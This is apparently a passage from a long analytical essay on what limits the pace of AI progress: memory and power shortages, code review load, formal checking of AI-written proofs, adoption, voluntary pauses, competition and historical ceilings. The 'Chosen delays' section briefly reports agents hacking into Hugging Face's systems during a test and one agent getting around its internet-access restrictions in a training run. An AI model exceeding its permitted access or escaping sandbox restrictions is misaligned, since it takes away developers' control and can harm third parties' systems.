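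Memory makers benefit from predictions of a long shortage. Samsung is moving 60 to 70 per cent of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts, which customers are more likely to sign if they fear running out. But customers are backing the predictions with their own money. They have reserved all the HBM4, the newest kind of HBM, that Samsung will make in 2027, according to TecnoAndroid's *Samsung avverte* (2026), and more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028.

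The shortage could also end because demand falls. By late October 2026, SK Hynix shares had lost just over half their value since the middle of the year, as investors worried that spending on AI would slow. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) discusses the risk of future overcapacity. A factory ordered during a shortage may open during a glut. Memory would then stop being the bottleneck partly because AI companies had slowed down.

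### Electricity and grid connections

Epoch AI forecast in August 2024 that electric power would probably be the first limit on the largest training runs. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that his company lacked buildings with power and could end up with chips it couldn't plug in.

The world as a whole can generate enough electricity for data centres. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* cites the IEA's estimate that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and will use 950 in 2030, when they will account for about 3 per cent of global demand. That implies growth of about 14 per cent a year, a little slower than the 17 per cent growth in 2025.

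The difficulty with electricity is delivering a lot of it to one place. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett 2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but can't get it to where they need it. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI and its partners are building, should draw 1.2 gigawatts at its peak. That is about 44 times the 27 megawatts that Epoch AI estimated for the cluster that trained Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024.

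Projects often wait years for a grid connection. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 GW of projects in connection queues worldwide. Most of that cannot be counted as demand from AI, because it also includes wind and solar farms and batteries. The IEA estimates that better grid technology and more flexible rules could connect up to 1,600 GW of it in the near term. Much of the wait therefore comes from how operators run the grid rather than from construction times.

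Queues also contain projects that nobody will build. In Britain, developers have proposed about 140 data centres that could need 50 GW in total, according to the IET, a professional body for engineers. That is 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand.

A widely reported comparison of growth rates overstates the power shortage, because data centres started from almost nothing. Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, reports the insurance broker Howden's finding that power demand from American data centres has grown by 19 per cent a year since 2000, while the grid has grown by 2 per cent. Using Epoch AI's 2024 figures, 19 per cent of about 40 GW of data-centre capacity is roughly 8 GW a year, and 2 per cent of a 1,200 GW grid is 24 GW. If both rates continued, data centres would need all of the grid's yearly growth by the early 2030s. That would still be a serious problem, because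 other users need more power too.

Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own power. Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in gas turbines at its sites, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. But IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* found that many on-site gas projects were still at an early stage. AI data centres are hard for a small power plant to supply because their demand can rise and fall very quickly.

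On-site power has run into another bottleneck, a shortage of gas turbines and transformers. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* finds that off-grid plants need many of the same components as grid-connected ones. In RAND's scenarios, which are illustrations rather than forecasts, disrupted supplies of key components for grid-connected systems cut the capacity available in 2030 by 7 to 31 per cent.

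### Overlapping shortages

The limits overlapped, and nobody fully removed any of them before the next one appeared.

| Limit | Early public warning | What eased it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | October 2022 | Data generated by AI, training by trial and reward | Eased |
| Chip packaging | September 2023 | New packaging lines | Eased |
| Memory | May 2024 | Production switched from ordinary memory | Still severe, and probably worse in 2027 |
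| Electric power | August 2024 (forecast), late 2025 (shortage) | On-site gas plants | Partly eased |

Whether the intervals between warnings shrank depends on how we date the power shortage. If we use Epoch AI's forecast, they are 11, 8 and 3 months, which looks like a dramatic acceleration. If we use Nadella's statement, they are 11, 8 and about 18 months. Like the patent dates in the cotton industry, these dates don't show when each shortage began to limit progress. Developers had started to work around the text shortage before it clearly held them back.

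Because the shortages overlap, it is less useful to ask which one is the real bottleneck. A company that can get memory in 2027 but a grid connection only in 2029 cannot open its data centre until 2029, even if the memory arrives sooner. Another company with its own power plant may be waiting only for memory. Bottlenecks can therefore differ across the industry, and easing one still helps some firms.

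### Epoch's 2024 forecast in hindsight

Epoch AI asked how large a training run each constraint would allow by 2030, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP. If training runs grew fourfold a year, one in 2030 would take about 2×10²⁹, or 10,000 times as many.

| Constraint | Largest run it would allow by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
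| Chip production | 1×10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Communication delays between chips | 3×10³⁰ to 1×10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. It expected power to become the first limit, followed by chips, and it was least certain about data.

The supply of power has grown faster than Epoch AI's central estimate, which was that the capacity of American AI data centres would grow by about 47 per cent a year, roughly doubling in two years. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that the IEA used satellite images to track 93 large AI sites around the world. Their capacity rose from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years, and it should reach 50 GW when they are complete. The difference is too large to ignore, although the two counts cover different sites and new sites grow fast at first.

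Epoch AI forecast that the number of AI processors made each year would grow by 30 to 100 per cent, and that each new chip would be about 44 per cent faster than the previous year's. Together these imply that computing power would grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, near the top of that range. The capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, so chips and software must also have become better suited to that work, or companies must have given it a larger share of their machines.

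The forecast was less successful on memory. Epoch AI knew that HBM was scarce in 2024, but its main concern for 2030 was power. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports that in April 2025 Epoch AI again expected companies to get the chips and money they needed but possibly run short of power. Memory prices have since risen fivefold, which makes the expectation about chips look optimistic. Epoch AI could still be right that power will be the main constraint in 2030. TechRadar reports an expectation that shortages of chips and memory will ease by late 2027 or early 2028, while a lack of power could halt new data centres by 2030. If SK Hynix is right, both shortages will last until 2030.

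A larger supply of computing power also doesn't guarantee larger training runs. Epoch AI assumed that a company could devote about 80 per cent of its computing power to one run. It later estimated that power demand was split about equally between training, experiments and running finished models. If a company used only a third of its computing power for its largest run, that run would be 2.4 times smaller. At fourfold growth a year, this would delay a run of a given size by only seven or eight months. As long as growth continues, the exact size of a constraint affects the date less than one might expect.

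Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, still describes growth on existing trends as feasible until 2030. It lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, along with tighter regulation and a loss of investor confidence.

### Money, AI and construction times

Money was the main reason some of these waits became shorter. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the capital spending of the largest technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025 and projects a further 75 per cent rise in 2026. Five companies now spend more than the world invests in oil and gas production.

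This spending can pay for more packaging lines or a gas plant beside the data centre, but it can't speed up every kind of construction. SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won (about $30 billion) on new capacity in 2026 and to return 100 trillion won to its shareholders. The company has enough money for more factories, but it is limited by the time they take to build and perhaps by its fear of building too many.

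| What a company needs | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Gas or solar plant | under 2 years |
| Electrical transformer | up to 2 years |
| Very large data centre | about 1 to 5 years |
| New memory production | at least 4 to 5 years |
| Grid connection for a new US power plant | about 5 years |
| Power station of more than 3 GW | about 5 years |
| Transmission line | about 10 years |

The memory figure is Chey's, and the data centre figure is the IEA's, as reported by Tom's Hardware. The others are Epoch AI's from 2024. The shortage of gas turbines has worsened since then, so a gas plant may now take longer.

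AI's clearest direct contribution was easing the shortage of text. Models generated training material and checked one another's work, and Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that such systems are already creating better data for their successors. The main step was computational, so it needed no new construction beyond the data centres.

AI has also contributed to chip design, but the measured gains are small. Genewein and colleagues cite AI improvements to circuits in production chips. These came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and tests computer programs. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's computing power on average. That is valuable for a company of Google's size, but at 2.6-fold growth a year, capacity rises by 0.7 per cent in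 less than three days.

Comparable measurements for construction are hard to find. AI may help engineers plan a factory or prepare a permit application, but there is no good evidence yet that it has made chip factories, power stations or transmission lines open much sooner. AI has had a large indirect effect on construction, because investors fund these projects in response to customers' demand for AI.

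### The industrial explosion

If construction sets the pace, AI could shorten the intervals much further by doing the construction itself. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought make this argument in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect three stages.

1. AI directs human workers, who become much more productive because they always have expert instructions. Physical output could rise tenfold within a few years.
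2. Robots replace the human workers, and robot factories build more robots and more factories. With present physical technology, the whole system could copy itself about once a year.
3. Far smaller machines, which build things almost atom by atom, eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure for the second stage, calculating from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss doubling times as short as a week and argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. One argument for that claim is that a robot factory can grow by copying itself exactly, whereas better software always requires a new idea.

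The doubling times could shrink because manufacturers get better with practice. In many industries, unit cost falls by a fairly steady percentage each time total production doubles. Suppose the first doubling of the robot stock takes a year and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. Ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase, would then take about four and a half years instead of ten, and the eleventh would take less than six weeks.

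The main difficulty with this calculation is the time it takes to build a factory. A factory that opens today is one that somebody ordered several years ago, when the economy had fewer machines to build it with. If *r* is the growth rate with no delay, and each new factory takes *L* years to start production, the actual growth rate *g* is given by:

g = r × e^(−gL)

The table shows the result for an economy that would otherwise double every year.

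| Time to build a factory | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| no delay | 1 year |
| 1 year | 1.6 years |
| 2 years | 2 years |
| 5 years | 3.1 years |
| 10 years | 4.6 years |

If everything took as long to build as new memory production does today, output would double about every three years. That would still be extraordinarily fast for a whole economy, but a hundredfold increase would take about twenty years, compared with under seven if output doubled every year. Supporters of the argument can answer that robots would work day and night and would build faster as well as in greater numbers, so the delay would shrink along with the cost. Whether the delay shrank enough would depend on steps such as installing and adjusting chipmaking equipment, which more workers can't always speed up.

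The robot industry is growing much more slowly than the argument requires. Epoch AI found that output doubles about every three years on average across robot types, and expects that it can't rise much above this trend until new factories open. Most components are plentiful, but the supply of high-precision reducers, a kind of gearbox used in robot joints, limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, or about 30 times current output. If production doubled every year, it would reach that limit in about five years unless suppliers expanded, which Epoch AI expects them to do.

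The weak-links argument applies here too, because a robot factory depends on memory chips, motors and electricity that it doesn't make. A memory-chip factory, in turn, needs some of the most complicated machines in the world. Yearly doubling therefore requires AI and robots to take over nearly the whole supply chain, including the mines, and to keep every part of it growing at about the same rate.

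Binder's estimate is for an economy in which this has already happened, so it doesn't show how long the transition would take. Falling construction times for chip factories would be better early evidence than impressive demonstrations by individual robots, because the factories are among the slowest parts of the chain to copy.

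## Human review, regulation and adoption

A chip factory takes years to build, but AI can write a program or a mathematical proof in hours. When output can be produced that quickly, the next bottleneck may be checking it, approving it and putting it to use. Software and mathematics offer the clearest evidence so far, because AI already produces a lot of both and much of what happens to it afterwards is recorded.

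### Code review at one company

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output, measured in pull requests, within twelve months. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

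The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To isolate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI increased output 1.46-fold. Output rose by only about 12 per cent when developers first adopted the tools, then kept growing as they used them more.

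The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

| Type of review | Share of pull requests at first | Share by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing. By the end, it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and 32 per cent of them had no human review. The number without human review was therefore about the same as the total number in early 2025.

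Careful human review hardly sped up. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. If the company had kept its old standard and each reviewer had kept the same workload, the volume could have grown only 1.5-fold.

It is unclear whether the company removed the bottleneck or only delayed its effects. The share of changes that developers had to reverse did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss hidden defects and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

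The developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry because the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

Evidence from other organisations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations with AI projects, found that human reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines of code over time, even on changes with no sign of AI use. This suggests reviewers were paying less attention, though the rate would also fall if they left the same number of comments on longer programs. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects accepted AI agents' pull requests faster, on average, than human ones, possibly because the agents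 had narrower tasks. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those written with AI took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance.

Review counts as thinking time if AI is allowed to do it. If a company requires a person to read every change, faster AI does not shorten the review, so it counts as waiting time. A policy change can therefore shorten an interval even when the technology stays the same.

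### From code to released software

Developers can open more pull requests without producing more useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured AI's effect at successive stages of production, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison because many were probably using AI privately.

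The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools: software that completes lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
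| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work between stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next. In the earlier two-input example, an elasticity of 0.25 would cap output at 1.26 times its starting level, however much the improving input grew. Their model has more stages, but it also implies that unlimited code would produce only a limited gain.

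The effect on users was smaller still. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025 in four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, though hardly at all in one. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. MIT Sloan, summarizing the research, also reports no matching rise in downloads or user reviews. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience.

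Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people need time to find them. People's attention could also be the limit. Someone who already spends three hours a day on a phone may just replace one app with another, so total use could stay flat even if the apps were getting better.

The study also doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where AI might save a lot of money without adding any downloads. Another limitation is that the developers in the study chose to adopt AI, possibly when they were about to start a busy period. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI, and by matching developers on their activity over the previous twelve weeks. The fall in AI's estimated effect from one stage to the next is probably more reliable than the size of any single effect, since a busy period should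 raise releases as well as commits.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased AI model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation that posed about 4,000 problems. The average result used as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

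Checking the manuscripts by hand would take far longer. If each one took a referee a 40-hour week, one person would need nearly 14 years to check them all. Mathematicians could share the work, but often only a few people can judge a result in a narrow field.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These 17 faulty manuscripts make up 2.4 per cent of the total, which is a minimum because it counts only the faults found so far.

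Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of OpenAI's results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Some papers are hard to check because they are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

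### What formal proof checking settles

A computer can do part of the refereeing. In a formal proof, every step is basic enough for a program to check. Many mathematicians write such proofs in a programming language called Lean. If the program accepts the proof, the stated theorem follows from the stated definitions and assumptions, no matter how long the argument is or whether anyone understands it.

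Writing formal proofs used to be slow, expert work, but AI has made it much faster. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September 2026 a group of Anthropic's AI agents produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. By 9 November the company could do this in 30 hours. The next day, a formal check confirmed a proof about prime numbers that the mathematician Harald Helfgott had first claimed in 2013. His argument eventually ran to more than 500 pages, and doubts about it had lasted 13 years.

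The most famous case came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with help from Claude. The formal version has 17 million lines. Two organisations that support Lean certified it the next day, after several independent programs had checked it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

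This is good evidence that AI can greatly speed up checking as well as production. A person still has to confirm that the formal theorem means what its author claims, but the amount of work depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, not on the length of the proof. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because Lean's standard library already contained an agreed statement of it. An obscure result that relies on new definitions takes more work to confirm.

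Mistakes at that point can be hard to spot. OpenAI published a paper with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a formal proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two did not match. Hansen thinks that the formal proof does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the one in the paper. The formal check therefore gave readers no assurance that the paper's own argument was correct.

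A similar dispute surrounds OpenAI's claim to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, rests on a sound foundation. The company gave its 1,147-page proof to a group of physicists, who kept it private for about a month before releasing it. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a highly critical post on a Columbia University mathematics site, argues that the physicists' assessments mostly check whether the formal code agrees with the written claims, and denies that the result solves half of the official prize problem. A proof checker can't resolve that disagreement, because the dispute is about what the theorem achieves.

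At first, most of OpenAI's October results lacked even the protection of a formal proof. Quanta Magazine reports that about a third had one, while Infobae, citing OpenAI's collection, puts the share at about 42 per cent of the main results. OpenAI has promised to keep adding formal proofs, which may explain the difference. At the speeds Anthropic reports, formal proofs of the remaining results could follow quickly.

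Understanding the proofs is taking longer. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Fields Medal winner James Maynard said nobody yet fully understands the Riemann proof. But mathematicians can sometimes use a result before they understand it. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reports that the number theorist Dongryul Kim found his own work simpler after OpenAI announced a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem. In late November the proof was still unchecked, and Kim didn't know whether anyone understood it. If it is wrong, any work that relies on it will need repair.

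Human understanding therefore does not have to slow the production of theorems. AI could build on its own verified results, and people might never catch up. But human understanding is a bottleneck for people who want mathematics to explain why something is true, and perhaps for engineers who need to know when a result applies.

### Permission and trust

The software company could relax its own review rules, but a drug company can't skip clinical trials, and an airline can't certify its own new aircraft. In fields like these, regulators control checks that producers would often like to shorten.

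The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI spreads slowly in such fields for good reasons. Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A medical tool has to work on new patients, with different equipment and staff, and someone has to observe whether it does. Mathematics doesn't have this problem, because a proof that passes its check in one place will pass everywhere.

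AI could even lengthen the wait for permission. Suppose an agency with no backlog can decide 100 applications a year, and AI makes applications so easy to prepare that the agency starts to receive 300. After one year 200 applications are waiting, and after three years 600. A new applicant would then wait six years. The agency could use AI to reject weak applications quickly or hire more staff, but either would require changes to its procedures and perhaps to the law.

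### How fast firms adopt AI

Narayanan and Kapoor apply their argument to the whole economy. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, adoption (when people start to use a product) and diffusion (when its use spreads through society). Better models speed up invention, but diffusion depends on how fast people learn new habits and organisations change their procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades. Genewein and colleagues accept this as one possibility, in which even human-level AI would have effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones.

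Narayanan and Kapoor note that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Use has grown since then, but the difference between how many people use AI and how much they use it still matters. A firm that summarises its meetings with a chatbot counts as an adopter, and so does a firm that has rebuilt its whole business around AI.

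The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, measured by the same US Census Bureau question. The figures appear in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and in Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would use AI in a little under five years. If adoption followed an S-curve, it would take about three and a half years, and neither pace would be slow by historical standards.

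Profits have lagged behind use. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on their earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37 per cent. This fits the idea that organisations are slow to turn a new tool into results. But profit is a poor measure of progress, because if every firm in an industry cuts its costs by the same amount, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged.

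### Electric motors in factories

The economic historian Paul David (1990) gave the classic account of such a delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power driving machinery in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. The large gain in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first stations opened.

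Factories were slow to benefit from electricity because they were laid out for steam. A steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. At first many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some energy but left the work unchanged. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But few wanted to scrap a working factory, so much of the delay was the wait for old buildings and equipment to wear out.

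In the hurdle-race model, cheap electric power removed one bottleneck and factory design became the next. David estimated that the spread of electric motors accounted for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s. An observer in 1900 who looked only at productivity figures would have badly underestimated the technology's eventual effect.

AI may spread faster than electric motors did. It reaches customers through computers and networks they already own, and it can help redesign the organisation that uses it, for example by rewriting old software or training staff. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger where the delay comes from trust, law or experience that people gain only by using a product than where it comes from paperwork or programming.

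New firms can also avoid part of the delay, because they have no old factory to scrap. In David's account, the industries that gained first from electric motors were growing quickly and building new plants. Similarly, at the software company, AI raised output by 44 per cent in collections of code created since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. However, the newer code also uses more modern technology, and He and colleagues can't separate that effect from the effect of age.

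A start-up built around AI could therefore overtake an established company before it finishes reorganising. The start-up would still have to win customers, which, judging by the app marketplaces, is difficult when AI lets thousands of other start-ups launch at once. In banking or medicine, it would also need the same licences as everyone else.

### Chosen delays

In 2026 some AI companies slowed their own work on purpose. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training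 environments for several weeks.

On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around restrictions on its internet access. The company then paused training and other work that let its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters reported at the end of the month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for a wider slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI.

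A chosen delay differs from a technical limit because the people who impose it can end it without inventing anything. Trends in chips or algorithms are therefore little help in predicting how long it will last. Better AI tends to shorten technical delays, for example by finding a new material sooner. But it may lengthen chosen delays, because a more capable model can do more damage and may need more testing.

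Companies can also make up some of the lost progress after a pause. If a company stopped training for a year but kept installing chips at the recent rate, it would restart with more than twice as much computing power. The pauses of 2026 were far shorter. If algorithms improve threefold in a year, they improve by about 4 per cent in two weeks.

The two kinds of delay can overlap. OpenAI said that it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. The pause will be brief if those safeguards are easy to build, but if nobody knows how to control the next model reliably, the company faces a research problem, and AI could shorten the delay by helping to solve it. Waiting is still a choice, because a less careful company could continue training without the safeguards.

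### Competition

Competition makes any voluntary check harder to keep. Genewein and colleagues point out that the pressure to automate a task grows once the people doing it become the bottleneck. A software firm whose rivals let AI approve changes may have to do the same or fall behind. Customers can counter this pressure by refusing to buy from a supplier whose code nobody has read, but they may not be able to tell whether anyone has read it until something goes wrong.

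AI companies face the same pressure. According to Semafor and the newsletter Transformer, in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Governments compete as well. In late September, President Donald Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News and the Associated Press reported.

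A company's lead over its competitors limits how long it can delay AI progress by stopping alone. If the second-best laboratory is three months behind the leader and keeps its pace, a year-long pause by the leader delays the most advanced AI in the world by only three months. A longer delay would require the second laboratory to stop too, and then the third and so on, including laboratories in other countries. Each would need some way to check that the others had stopped.

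## Limits that no later invention removes

A company can end a voluntary pause, and engineers can usually find a way around a shortage of chips or power. The single-barrier view instead predicts a limit that stops progress on every route. The best historical candidate is a shortage of energy that kept farming societies below a certain level for about sixteen centuries. Societies eventually overcame that limit, but the laws of physics set others that are permanent.

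### The ceiling on farming societies

Ian Morris's index of social development, which earlier served as evidence that growth has sped up, also records a very long halt. Morris (2010), in *Social Development*, uses the index to measure how well a society can control its surroundings and achieve its aims. He scores the leading region of the West, which in his scheme began in the Middle East, and of the East, which was mostly China. Each region can earn up to 250 points for each of four traits:

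- energy captured per person, including food and fuel
- the size of the largest city, which stands in for the ability to organise people
- the ability to make war
- information technology, from literacy to electronic communication.

The higher score for each trait in the year 2000 counts as 250, so the scale ends at 1,000.

| Region and date | Score |
|---|---|
| Roman Empire, 175 | just over 43 |
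| West, 900 | 29 |
| China, 1200 | 43 |
| China, 1400 | 36 |
| West, 1700 | 41 |
| West, 1800 | 51 |
| West, 1900 | 170 |
| West, 2000 | 906 |

In *Growth*, Morris argues that Rome, and Song dynasty China a millennium later, reached the highest level possible for a purely agrarian society. Such a society gets most of its energy from plants, as food for people and animals and as wood for fires, and the land can grow only so much. In both cases growth turned into stagnation and then collapse. No society exceeded this limit until the eighteenth century, when Britain began to release the energy stored in fossil fuels.

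The West did not regain the score of Rome's peak until the early 1770s, nearly 1,600 years later. For much of that time it was far below the ceiling, and in 900 its score was a third lower than Rome's had been. Morris (2022), in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, finds that energy use per person in the world's leading region fell between 100 and 600, and regained the Roman level only in about 1100, in China. A runner who fails to clear a hurdle stays in front of it, so the image of a race leaves out the possibility that a society loses ground and has to cover it again.

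### How solid the ceiling was

In *How Big Should Historians Think?* (2011), the historian Kenneth Pomeranz finds the idea of a hard ceiling plausible but far from proven. He points out that energy makes up 75 to 90 per cent of most social development scores before the Industrial Revolution. Saying that farming societies could not get past 43 points is therefore close to saying that they could not use more energy than their land supplied, which is true almost by definition. He thinks "power" would be a better name than "social development" for what the index measures.

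Other kinds of progress barely affect the score. Between 3000 BC and 1800, from before the chariot to the armies of Napoleon, the West's score for its ability to make war rose by only half a point. Gunpowder, the compass and printing all spread to Europe while the ceiling was still in place. So the shortage of energy limited how much people could produce, but it did not stop every kind of progress.

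City sizes provide a partly independent check. Rome had about a million people, and two Chinese capitals, Chang'an and Kaifeng, probably matched it centuries later without clearly passing it. Currie (2014), in *Developing Scales of Development*, considers city size the most objective of the four traits and finds that it rises and falls in East and West much as the whole index does. But some historians estimate that Chang'an and Hangzhou had two million people each, which would put the limit on cities twice as high. Currie also objects that Morris set some of the war-making scores by comparing East and West directly, which builds part of the answer into the index.

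Another difficulty is that China had reached 50 points by 1800, about 16 per cent above Rome's peak, before it industrialised. Morris thinks his scores are probably within 10 per cent of the truth. The real ceiling may therefore have been somewhat higher than 43, or less rigid than he suggests.

It is also unclear whether reaching the ceiling caused the collapses. Pomeranz notes that Morris has only two cases and that historians can recognise a ceiling only by looking back. A society might stay at its limit for a long time until an epidemic, an invasion or bad leadership brought it down. Others may have reached similar limits and found new resources before anything went wrong, in which case nobody would have noticed a ceiling.

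DeLong's *Malthusian History Not Static* gives a more social explanation. Periods of rapid advance, such as the Dutch Golden Age, tended to settle into a state that was prone to decay, in which invention slowed and elites defended the existing order. If that was the main problem in Rome and China, more inventors would not have helped much, because powerful people had little use for their inventions. A better steam engine might have ended the wait if the problem was energy instead.

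On either explanation, these societies spent many centuries at or below a level people had already reached once. The agrarian ceiling was therefore close to being a barrier, even though people eventually removed it, and nobody alive in the year 500 could have known whether it was permanent.

### Ceilings on single technologies

Many devices are already close to a permanent limit. The philosopher Vinding writes in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that electric motors turn about 90 per cent of the electricity they use into motion. No motor can exceed 100 per cent, so a perfect one would do only 11 per cent more work with the same electricity. The best solar panels convert more than 40 per cent of the sunlight that reaches them, so even a perfect panel would produce at most about 2.5 times as much electricity from the same sunlight. Vinding counts such limits among his reasons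 for doubting that growth will explode.

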